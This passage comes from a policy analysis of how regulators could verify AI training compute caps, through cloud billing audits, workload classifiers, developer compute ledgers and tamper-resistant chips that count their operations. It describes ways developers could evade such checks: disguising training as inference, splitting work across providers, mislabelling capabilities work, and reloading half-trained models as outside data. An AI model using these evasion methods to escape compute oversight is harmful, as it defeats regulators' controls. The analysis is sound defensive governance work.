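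Finally, the provider sends BIS or an accredited auditor a report twice a year, listing each customer's total FLOP with the billing and utilisation records behind it. The provider carries out all four steps itself, so the procedure is closer to self-reporting with supporting records than to an inspection. No system for accrediting auditors exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of the methods in their paper depend on documents that a company could falsify. They rate this procedure as novel, relatively invasive and of medium effectiveness, meaning that a sophisticated actor could evade it. The ratings are their own judgement, as nobody has tested the procedure.

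To limit the intrusion, they suggest auditing only customers in high-risk jurisdictions who use more than a certain number of GPU-hours in a quarter. If a compute cap exempted use below a similar threshold, a licensed developer could split its work among providers to stay under the threshold at each one, which is called compute structuring. Each provider would therefore have to report the developer's use from the first GPU-hour.

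### Half-yearly reports and a 100-day run

Slow reports are tolerable when the rule limits a provider's sales, because BIS could still punish the provider or refuse it more chips afterwards. They are much less useful for a training licence, because the developer has the model once the run is over.

A developer with a licence for 10^26 FLOP might rent 40,000 H100s from one provider for 100 days. At 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, the chips perform 1.37 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so the run passes the cap on its 74th day and ends 37 percent over. If the provider's reporting periods end on 30 June and 31 December, the start date determines how much of the run the June report can cover.

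| Run starts | Share of cap used by 30 June | Run passes the cap | Run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 137% | 15 March | 10 April |
| 1 April | 124% | 13 June | 9 July |
| 1 May | 83% | 13 July | 8 August |
| 1 June | 41% | 13 August | 8 September |

For the January run, the reporting period closes 81 days after training has finished. The April run is still going on 30 June, but it is already well over the cap. The regulator could stop the May run in time only by acting at once on a report filed within about 12 days. The June run leaves more time, but its total looks harmless, so the regulator would have to notice how fast it was growing. A regulator could act before the breach for about 40 percent of possible start dates if every report arrived the moment its period closed, and for 24 percent if providers had a month to prepare their reports.

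A faster run leaves even less time. Heim and colleagues estimated that a developer would need about 60,000 H100s running at 34 percent utilisation for 90 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. But at the H100's peak 16-bit speed, those figures give 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the run would pass 10^26 after 57 days.

More frequent reporting would solve much of the problem. In the 40,000-chip example, the developer uses 1.4 percent of its cap each day and 9.6 percent each week. If the regulator could act on each report immediately, daily or weekly reporting would limit the overrun to roughly those amounts. Egan and Heim wanted providers to monitor use continuously, so that their checks began before a customer reached the threshold. They also observed that contracts often specify the total compute in advance. An order for 96 million chip-hours would have revealed the problem before training began, provided that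 the developer bought it all from one provider. Half-yearly audits would still be useful for checking whether the more frequent reports were accurate.

### What a provider's records contain

To bill customers, a cloud provider records what hardware each customer requested and how many hours they had it. Heim and colleagues think it is very difficult or impossible for customers to alter this information. Many providers also monitor power consumption and network traffic across a cluster to keep it running properly, and some measure how busy each chip is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the use of such records as deployable now, the highest of its four feasibility ratings. The main limitation it identifies is that each provider's records cover only its own customers.

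Cloud bills record how long a customer had a machine more precisely than how much the customer used it. According to Heim and colleagues, providers charge for on-demand machines in units of seconds to hours, but for reserved machines in units of days to months. A bill for a reserved month therefore shows only how much compute the customer could have used. Enforcing a cap on actual operations would also require utilisation readings, which not every provider keeps.

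Some customers buy a service instead of renting chips. Heim and colleagues exclude services that only offer access to a ready-made model, but include platforms flexible enough for customers to run their own programs. A managed fine-tuning service falls between the two. The customer uploads data and receives an adjusted model, and the provider would have to work out which of its chips did the training and for how long.

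Resale also complicates auditing, because if a company rents chips from a large provider and sublets them, the provider's bills name only the intermediary. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate such subletting where relevant, and rules that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have required foreign resellers to identify their customers too. Under a cap, the intermediary would need to report like any other provider, and the original provider would need to mark the hours as resold. Otherwise the registry could miss those hours or count them twice.

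The largest gap is probably the chips that developers own. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on its own cluster, so there was no cloud bill to audit. Heim and colleagues would give a company that supplies its own compute the same duties as other compute providers, but they recognise that it would then be reporting on itself. They suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers, and perhaps licences for the providers. They have similar concerns about a cloud company in a close financial partnership with a developer, since both gain if the model is finished quickly.

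Even complete records from different clouds could not automatically be added together. Chip-hours are easy to add when the chips are the same, but FLOP totals are comparable only if each provider has used the same peak rate, kind of utilisation and treatment of idle time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has called for a common standard for compute accounting, noting that the large clouds each give customers tools for tracking their spending. It contrasts compute with money, since a company can use several banks and still keep one set of books under accepted accounting rules.

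Heim and colleagues found that no major provider publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices use. A regulator would therefore do better to collect basic usage records and convert them to compute itself, at a fixed rate per chip-hour. Each record would need the licence number, chip model, number of chips, and the allocation's start and end times.

### Telling training from other work

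The audit adds up all of a customer's jobs whatever their purpose, which is reasonable for a limit on sales. If a training licence exempted inference, the provider would need a way to check, without reading the code, whether the developer had correctly labelled its jobs as training or inference.

A customer's order gives some evidence of what the customer plans to run. Heim and colleagues expected a customer that rents tens of thousands of chips with very fast links between them to be training a large model. During such a run, they expected fairly constant utilisation, regular patterns of communication between machines and little internet traffic. But companies also serve popular models from large clusters, so size alone is weak evidence. Researchers have therefore tried to find more precise signs of training.

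*An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 95 percent accuracy in identifying which of 26 kinds of neural network a job was training, using each chip's utilisation, memory, temperature and power readings. The readings came from 3,430 labelled jobs on a research cluster, released with *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022). All of the jobs were AI training, so the result cannot show how well anyone could separate training from inference or other kinds of computing. The 95 percent figure often appears in this debate. Heim and colleagues cited it for distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* later described it as accuracy in identifying AI training, but the experiment tested neither.

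The figure may also overstate how well the method would work for a cloud provider. Many jobs used several chips, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 recordings. Weiss and colleagues split the recordings, rather than the jobs, between training and testing, so their classifier could be trained on one chip in a job and tested on another that was probably behaving in much the same way. Their best results also came from summaries of entire recordings, which a provider would have only after the job ended. The cluster had 448 V100 chips, an older Nvidia model, and Heim and colleagues warned that a production cloud would have far more varied hardware and software. They added that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer.

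Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether standard chip counters can distinguish training from other work. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, on nine models of Nvidia chip. Once a second they read nine counters, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, and it wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the non-training work.

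Those rates apply to windows of 30 seconds. A chip running only inference goes through 2,880 windows in a day, so at the average rate it would trigger about 88 false alarms. A provider could reduce them by waiting for many alarms in a row. This would help less if the errors were concentrated in certain kinds of work, because a customer doing that work would set off the alarm constantly.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to evade their own classifier. They ran training in short bursts between batches of inference, slowed the chips down and imitated mining. Before the classifier was trained on any disguised workloads, it caught as little as 6 percent of some of the earliest disguises. After training on other disguises, it usually caught new ones, but its detection rate fell to between 43 and 87 percent when the evader knew how it worked. Disguised training spread over several chips was easier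 to catch, with a detection rate of at least 99.6 percent. This is encouraging for large runs, although the biggest machine they used had eight chips.

The counters are only useful if the customer cannot falsify them. In an ordinary cloud rental, the provider controls the underlying system and can read the counters itself. If a customer rents the bare machine and supplies all the software, the provider would need a separate way to read the chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around a chip's power cables instead of using the counters. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, but they tested only a single H200 chip.

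They also found that their four disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so a developer would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours for the same training. Disguising training could still be worthwhile if the cap exempted inference hours, but if all hours counted, it would only use up the licence faster.

A meter on a data centre's power supply would be simpler than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rhythm in power use during a large training run, when thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second. In simulations, they detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. An operator could hide most five-minute stretches by varying the amount of work in each step, but a full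 day of observation still exposed at least 87 percent of such runs. In small training tests, this disguise required roughly two to nearly four times the compute to produce an equally good model.

Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre. In their simulation, one main job uses 90 percent of the building's AI power, which fits a developer's own training site better than a cloud shared by many customers. Other work with a similar rhythm would set off the same alarm.

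Newer training methods may further blur the distinction between training and inference. In these experiments, a small amount of training hidden among a lot of inference was one of the hardest disguises to detect. Reinforcement learning produces a similar mixture without any intent to deceive, because it involves generating a lot of text. A classifier might label most of those hours as inference, and a developer could sincerely argue that they should not count against its cap. For now, these classification methods seem better suited to choosing which customers to question than to deciding how much to subtract from a balance.

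### Privacy and trade secrets

Cloud companies promise not to look at what their customers run, and some sell "confidential computing", which uses hardware features to make looking technically impossible. Egan and Heim expected strong industry resistance to any rule that weakened those promises. They responded that the provider already knows the chip-hours and the type of cluster from the customer's order, so it can report them without seeing any code or data. Rahman and Tajdari make the same argument for their counters, which measure physical effects such as heat and power.

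This reply is convincing for billing records but weaker for more detailed signals. The 95 percent result is a reason for caution, because Weiss and colleagues could tell which known network a customer was training from readings much like those that Rahman and Tajdari say reveal nothing about content. An unpublished design would be harder to identify, because nobody would have labelled examples of it. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and even the parameters of neural networks. A provider could reduce the risk by analysing the readings itself, deleting them soon afterwards and passing on only the conclusion.

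The total can be sensitive too. A competitor that saw a developer's daily FLOP could tell when a large run had begun and roughly how big the model would be. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep the details and report only when they have reason to suspect a violation. That works for a threshold, but a registry cannot keep a running balance if it receives reports only on suspicious customers. It would need every licensed developer's figures, so access to them should be restricted. A provider checking whether a job fits within the licence needs only a yes or no, not the amount the developer has bought from its rivals.

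Privacy law is probably a smaller obstacle than it looks, at least within one country, because data-protection rules such as the EU's mainly protect individuals, and the customers here are a few large companies. Cross-border cases are harder. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and a foreign developer may not want an American cloud company reporting its training runs to Washington. Heim and colleagues propose that, among allies, the provider could report to the government of the customer's own country, which would then share some of the information. For a cap, the two governments would also have to agree on which of them tracked how much compute the customer had left.

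## Accounting for all of a developer's compute: the disclosure proposals of November 2026

A cloud provider knows how many chip-hours it sold to a developer but can only infer how they were used. The developer knows, because its own staff and software start the jobs. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published two proposals under which developers would record all the compute they use and let an outsider check the record. Both are meant to support "pacing", or deliberately delaying the arrival of more capable AI.

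In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) outlines these disclosures (VCAD). Companies would regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and serving customers, and third-party auditors would verify the reports. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) work out a procedure and add a limit on capabilities R&D, the research and training that make models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), the version on the group's blog, includes a rough estimate that holding this work to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems.

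Lifland argues that almost any rule short of switching the chips off needs such a record, because a company could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored compute. A training licence needs one too, because a regulator that meters only the licensed cluster cannot tell whether the developer's other chips are contributing to the run.

### What goes into the ledger

Dean and Larsen propose that each company log all its work in one database. Every entry would include the GPU-hours, chip type and time window, along with details that depend on the kind of work.

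| Type of work | User | What ran | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | Employee who owns the job | Code and datasets | The AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started |
| Serving customers | Customer's access key or login | Model and amount of text | Whether the text feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Access key | Model and amount of text | Whether the text feeds into training, and any R&D jobs launched |
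| Monitoring | Owner | Model and amount of text | The work being monitored |

In their sample database, one R&D entry covers 96,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips and names the job's owner, the training script and the dataset. For conversations with a model, the company would also keep the transcript, unless it has agreed with the customer not to store one. An auditor could not read those conversations but could still count the hours they used.

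The links are the most useful part for a compute cap. An AI agent might start a job that generates data for a second job, which trains a model on another provider's chips. By following the links, an auditor could add up the compute behind one model wherever the work took place, which no single provider can do. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers might regulate developers or families of models when individual models differ by only a little fine-tuning, and the ledger would also suit that approach.

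The company then converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publishes the ratios it used. The simplest ratio compares peak FLOP/s, but chips also differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data, so Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips for inference on all three. Suppose a new chip has 2.5 times the H100's peak rate but only 1.7 times its memory speed. A million hours on it equal 2.5 million H100-hours for work limited by arithmetic, as much training is, and 1.7 million for work limited by memory. A company that applied the lower ratio to everything would understate arithmetic-limited training on that chip by 32 percent. Even a 10 percent error in the ratio would shift the company's total by 5 percent if the chip supplied half its compute. Such errors are another reason for the regulator to set the ratios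 under a cap.

Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't gain much capability from the work that isn't counted. The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

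Their example shows the result before and after a company moves compute away from capabilities R&D.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer use that feeds into training counts towards capabilities, so the capabilities share falls from 66 to 20 percent. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a follow-up post by elifland and romeo (2026), also defines the cap as a percentage, so the permitted compute grows with the company, which it would not do under a licence for a fixed number of FLOP. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If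 this company's computing capacity grew as fast, 20 percent of it in a year would equal 66 percent of it today.

A licence would also need a different classification, because the auditor would have to decide which jobs contributed to the licensed model. A regulator can sometimes avoid classifying work, as with the minimum shares mentioned earlier, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the required safety research, with limited exceptions, so a company that used this compute to improve capabilities would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But publication is a poor check on a licensed training run, because the code is among the developer's most valuable secrets.

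### Reports every two weeks

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report every two weeks. It would explain the method, list discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve and estimate the error rate. This would be a large improvement on half-yearly audits, but two weeks is still slow for a cap. In the earlier example of 40,000 H100s and a licence for 10^26 FLOP, the developer uses 19 percent of the cap in that time.

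Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn in proportion to the compute they used. If 10 percent of that compute went to mislabelled projects, the sample would include at least one of them 96 percent of the time. If 2 percent did, the chance would be 45 percent for a single report and 97 percent over six reports with fresh samples. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that a sampled project was mislabelled.

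Companies would first include the reports in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Dean and Larsen want to move the reports as soon as possible to financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real liability. They expect this to encourage internal checks, because executives and directors would want to be sure the figures were true.

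An outside auditor would verify each report. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests giving auditors extensive internal access, like privileged employees have. It also suggests that staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if the government imposed harsh penalties. That seems optimistic for a metered licence, because an employee may know that a secret project exists without knowing how many chip-hours it has used.

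### The 6 percent estimate

Dean and Larsen do not consider this basic procedure robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They describe ways to defeat the logs and the classification, and propose additional auditing measures that they argue could keep the error at about 6 percent even under significant adversarial pressure.

They reach this figure by reasoning about attacks and defences, not by testing an audit. Someone could run such a test by planting known errors in a company's ledger and counting how many the auditor missed. Without that test, the estimate depends on assumptions about how completely the software logs each chip's work, how well reviewers classify that work, and whether the auditor knows about all the compute that serves the company. Larsen and Dean acknowledge that they published quickly and are not very confident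 in any given detail. Lifland rates confidence in the wider argument as medium.

Dean and Larsen worry most about two attacks, using compute outside the company and labelling capabilities work as something else. Both can happen without explicit deception, because staff who have to meet a target may interpret the categories generously. An auditor looking for forged records could miss this.

An error of 6 percent may be acceptable for pacing. If the error is measured against total compute, a company that reports using 15 percent of its compute for capabilities could be using 21 percent, which would weaken the slowdown considerably but not cancel it.

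One part of such an audit does have experimental support. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by a GPU over 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. A monitor fitted to the idling and inference readings flagged anything else. It caught at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. An auditor could use a similar monitor to check whether chips that a company lists as idle really are.

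That is a strong result, but it measures the detection of training on a chip, not the error in a whole company's accounts. If the same alarm rate held across 10,000 separately monitored chips, the auditor would receive more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. The monitor also has to learn from a recording that contains only permitted work. When the operator ran training during that recording, the monitor could miss later training and give no sign that anything was wrong.

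### Subtracting the verified uses

The compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart propose avoids some of the classification problem, because the verifier only has to check whether a forbidden run could fit into the chip-hours that remain unexplained. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, develop this residual test further. The verifier finds the remainder by subtraction:

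unexplained chip-hours = available chip-hours − verified chip-hours

Suppose a data centre has 20,000 H100s, which supply 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days, and the verifier confirms 40 million of them. In the other 3.2 million hours, the chips could have performed 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at the full peak rate. If the rule forbids runs above 10^25 FLOP, the data centre passes at the lower rate but fails at the full rate, and the verifier cannot be sure that a secret run would achieve only 40 percent.

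To confirm the declared uses, the verifier could repeat part of the work on a small cluster that both sides trust and check that the results match. Baker and colleagues would add sensors, such as power meters, to estimate the data centre's total computing. The declared jobs should add up to that estimate. A developer could still declare a real job but exaggerate the hours it needed, so the verifier has to know how efficiently the job could have run. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem, and Scher and Thiergart warn that showing that too few hours remain is not trivial for most ways of classifying work.

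The test also has to cover data centres that the verifier does not know about. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work took place as described, checking that it followed the rules, ruling out undeclared work in known data centres, and ruling out hidden data centres. A rational cheat would exploit the task the verifier does worst, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance of detection at that task.

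Someone could also combine a small amount of unexplained compute in a known data centre with a small hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, for example halving the threshold for each source. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, no more than 5 × 10^24 FLOP could then go unexplained at the known data centre, and the example above would pass only narrowly, even at 40 percent utilisation.

Baker and colleagues designed the framework for thousands of chips running for several months. Methods based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish smaller violations from statistical noise. A licence for 10^25 FLOP covers about 3,250 H100s running at 40 percent of peak throughput for 90 days, which is near the bottom of the range the framework was designed for.

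The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among what verifiers could check now or in the near future. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They expect that states could probably evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, but that interviews and whistleblower programmes could provide some assurance with little preparation.

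### When the error exceeds the cap

A 6 percent error is a serious problem on a large fleet. Peake reports in *AI Chip Architectures* that Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips and will also use up to a million TPUs. These chips differ from H100s, but their numbers make one million H100-equivalents a reasonable example of a large fleet.

At 40 percent of peak, that fleet performs 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Six percent of this is 1.8 × 10^26, nearly twice a licensed cap of 10^26. Even if the ledger is as accurate as Dean and Larsen hope, it could miss a second run as large as the licensed one.

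| Fleet, in H100-equivalents | 6% of its work in 14 days | 6% of its work in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 3,300,000 | 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

The last row shows the million-chip fleet after one more year of growth at the global rate. The percentage error is the same, but the missing compute has more than tripled while a cap fixed in FLOP has not changed.

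Random bookkeeping mistakes would partly cancel out over time. But the 6 percent figure is supposed to hold against deliberate cheating, and a company that found a way to hide that much could do so every period. Hiding it would not be easy, since 6 percent of the million-chip fleet is equivalent to 60,000 chips running constantly. Scattering the work among other jobs would make it less efficient, and many employees might notice.

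To keep the uncertainty below a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP cap over 90 days, the ledger would have to be accurate to about 0.3 percent of the fleet's compute. Confining the licensed run to named clusters and metering those separately would be more practical, because a 6 percent error on a run at the cap is only 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The regulator would then use the company-wide ledger mainly to look for signs that other clusters had helped, and would have to accept that it might miss small contributions.

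### Matching the ledger with providers' records

The regulator could make the ledger more reliable by checking it against cloud providers' bills and allocation records. It should compare raw hours for each provider, chip type and period, before anyone converts them to FLOP.

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s from provider A and 10,000 from provider B, and owns another 15,000. The records for two weeks might look like this, in millions of chip-hours:

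| Source of chips | Provider's record | Jobs in the ledger | Idle time in the ledger | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 6.72 | 6.20 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Provider B | 3.36 | 2.90 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Developer's own | None | 4.70 | 0.34 | Unknown |

The ledger accounts for all of A's hours, but B supplied 260,000 hours that the developer did not enter, enough for 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 percent of peak. A gap like this in one report could be a clerical error, but if it recurred for half a year, it would total almost half of a 10^25 FLOP cap. If the ledger instead listed more hours than a provider reported, that would suggest that the provider had omitted chips from its report or that the developer had entered a job under the wrong provider.

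The developer's own chips have no outside bill. The auditor could count the hardware, install power meters and check purchase records, but all of this requires access to the building. Even a perfect match with a provider's records does not show whether the developer described the jobs correctly.

The largest gap is compute that appears in neither set of records. It may come from a provider outside the scheme or from another company working on the developer's behalf. *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of an outside company that generates training data for a developer, and proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data. Lifland raises a similar concern about developers using other companies' public models for their own research. Dean and Larsen would have developers state in each report that they are not relying on outside compute in these ways. A licence could go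 further and require contractors to label any computing they do for the developer with its licence number, so that their providers would report the hours against the same cap.

These rules still depend on the regulator learning that the outside compute exists. Lifland therefore wants auditors to verify what chips a company has as well as how it allocates the chips' time. The auditors would need evidence from outside the company, such as chip sales and providers' customer lists. Koopmanschap and Barten expected about a million frontier chips to remain unaccounted for. If those chips matched H100s, their capacity would be about 17 times the 6 percent margin on the million-chip fleet. Most of them probably have no connection to a licensed developer, but an auditor with only the developer's ledger could not identify the ones that do.

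## Chips that count their own operations

Providers' records list chip-hours by customer, and a developer's ledger lists them by job. To find the compute used for one model, an auditor has to work out which customers and jobs contributed to it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chips count their own operations and attach the count to the data they produce. The total would then travel with the model from chip to chip, regardless of who owned them.

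The FlexHEG proposal puts each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a small second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, which can record the chip's work, sign statements about it and, if configured to, stop the chip from breaking a rule. If someone opens the enclosure, sensors trigger the erasure of the secret signing keys and could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues proposed it for rival states that might not trust any common inspector, but the same hardware could meter a licensed run across several commercial clouds.

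In principle, a developer could prove its compute use with cryptography alone, on ordinary chips. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI and recommends adding hardware instead. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reviews hardware that could produce the proofs more efficiently and lists seven open problems in making them practical.

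### How the count travels with the data

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the method. The operator first switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory. The guarantee processor gives the new session a random identifier and starts counting the chip's operations from zero. It also keeps a log of every other session whose work has reached the chip.

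Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor sends its whole log with the data. The receiving processor adds any sessions missing from its own log and, where both logs list the same session, keeps the higher count. The sum of all the entries is the number of operations that could have contributed to the data now on the receiving chip. At the end of training, it is the total number that could have contributed to the final model.

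Suppose a developer rents one chip from provider A and another from provider B to train a small model. The table shows each chip's log, in units of 10^18 FLOP.

| Step | Log on chip A | Log on chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Both chips work separately | A: 4 | B: 3 |
| A sends its results to B | A: 4 | A: 4, B: 3 |
| Both chips continue working | A: 5 | A: 4, B: 5 |
| B sends its results to A | A: 5, B: 5 | A: 4, B: 5 |

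The model on chip A took 10 units of compute in total. Separate entries keep A's first 4 units from being counted twice. If each chip had kept a single running total, B would have added those 4 units to its own count, and A would have added them again when the results came back, for a total of 14.

Neither provider has to know about the other. Even if the developer had rented the two chips under different company names, the model's log would still contain both sessions, because the count travels with the data and doesn't depend on which account paid for the chip.

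Each entry needs 16 bytes for the identifier and 12 for the count, so a log of a million sources takes about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small beside the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. The log adds about 3 percent to the time for a one-gigabyte transfer but doubles the time for a 30-megabyte one. Restarts also create new sessions, which add entries to the log. If Meta had switched off all 16,384 chips at each of the 466 interruptions in its Llama run, the log would have grown to about 210 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate machines could summarise the counts of whole groups of chips.

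The method assumes that each guarantee processor can get a reliable count from its own chip. The count might come from the chip's performance counters, the programs the chip runs or its power draw, so the earlier questions about number formats and recomputation remain. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 already has FLOP counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware, the low-level code that runs the chip. The paper describes them as suitable for cooperative providers but weak against anyone trying to cheat.

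The log also determines which operations count toward a model's total. It includes everything a chip has done since its last restart, so a chip that served customers for a week before joining the run would add that week's operations to the total unless the operator restarted it first. The log leaves out abandoned experiments if their results never reach the model, whereas a provider's meter would include them. It may also leave out some useful work. If fifty chips each generate an answer and the developer trains only on the best one, the log need not include the operations of the other forty-nine.

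### Enforcing the cap on the chip

Petrie and colleagues would also let the guarantee processor enforce a limit by blocking any operation that would take a run past it, including one that merges the results of earlier runs. A cap on one run would then need no outside registry to track how much of it had been used.

The logs can lag, because a chip's log includes another chip's work only after data arrives from it. If two clusters of 10,000 H100s exchanged results once an hour and ran at 40 percent of peak, each cluster's logs could omit up to 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP of the other's work. That is 0.14 percent of a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a far smaller gap than a fortnightly report would leave.

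A licence that covers several models would still need a registry to add up their totals. The registry could combine the logs the same way the chips do, so if one teacher model had helped to train two others, it would count the teacher's compute only once. For a single model, the developer could keep most of the details private, because the guarantee processors could turn a list of contributions into one signed statement that the model took less than a certain number of FLOP. A regulator could use that statement to check a ceiling, but would need the actual figure to keep a running balance.

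### Data from outside

Chips have to accept outside data for training, which gives a developer a way to hide earlier work. The developer could save a half-trained model, load it onto newly restarted chips as if it were ordinary data, and continue training with an empty log.

Petrie and Aarne suggest two defences. In both, the guarantee processor records a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of whatever comes in. In the first, an auditor could inspect the data and certify that people had produced it. In the second, the chips could accept only data whose fingerprint had been on public record for some time, such as three months. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run, a developer who wanted 10^27 would need ten runs in a row. The nine waits between them would take 27 months (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and arrive at 30). They think a delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop parallel runs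 from helping each other.

These defences would also hinder ordinary training. Developers use a lot of text written by other models, which an auditor could not certify as human work. Text generated on FlexHEG chips could come with a log, but text from other chips would have to wait, as would recent conversations with customers. The chips could accept small amounts of unexplained data, as long as the logs recorded how much had accumulated.

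The same rule would cover a provider without the new hardware. If provider C had only ordinary chips, its results would enter the run as outside data, and the developer could not use them until an auditor approved them or the delay had passed. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to rent only from metered providers.

The count is less useful once a model leaves the protected chips. A developer could train several smaller models separately, each within the limit, and then build a system that sends each question to the model that handles it best. Petrie and colleagues expect that using smaller models would make the system perform worse, so a limit could still work if regulators set it with this tactic in mind. They also suggest that regulators look for many similar training runs at the same time.

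### Prepaid allowances

Offline licensing is a simpler idea, and the chip budgets that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose are based on it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) presents a version that might need only a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file that identifies one chip and gives it an allowance. The chip checks the signature, records the licence number to prevent reuse, and counts down the allowance as it runs. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until its owner supplies another licence.

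Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.8 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, it would last 154 hours. Cycles pass whether or not the chip does any arithmetic, so the licence effectively limits how long the chip can run. In 154 hours, an H100 could perform at most 5.5 × 10^20 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. A regulator could therefore divide a cap of 10^25 FLOP into about 18,000 of these licences and spread them over chips at four providers. With these licences, the chips could not exceed the cap, even if the providers never filed a report. The regulator would have to halve the number of licences if the developer might use 8-bit arithmetic.

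This would solve the timing problem that makes half-yearly audits weak, but each licence is tied to a chip rather than to a training run. A developer could therefore add chips that the regulator had licensed for serving customers to the run. The regulator would have to limit the allowances of every chip the developer could access, or combine the two methods and renew licences only after seeing the model's log.

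Licensing operations in advance also ties up compute that the developer may never use. In Petrie's design, a chip loses the rest of its allowance when it powers off. Owners could stockpile licences and keep running their chips after the regulator had stopped issuing them, so Petrie suggests requiring proof that a chip has used its old licences before it gets more. The chip's tamper-resistant memory may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for recording used licences. If each licence took one bit, 100 bits would last about 21 months of constant use at the sample licence size. Larger licences would last longer, but the regulator would have fewer chances to intervene.

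Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a version that would be harder to break. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling an essential function such as addition or the routing of data. A block would start at zero, receive an allowance of operations through a signed licence, and subtract one for every operation it authorised. When the allowance ran out, the block would stop its part of the chip, making the chip's results useless. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100's area. That allows 40,000 transistors per block, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers tight because each block would also need protection against electrical attacks.

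### Who has to trust the hardware

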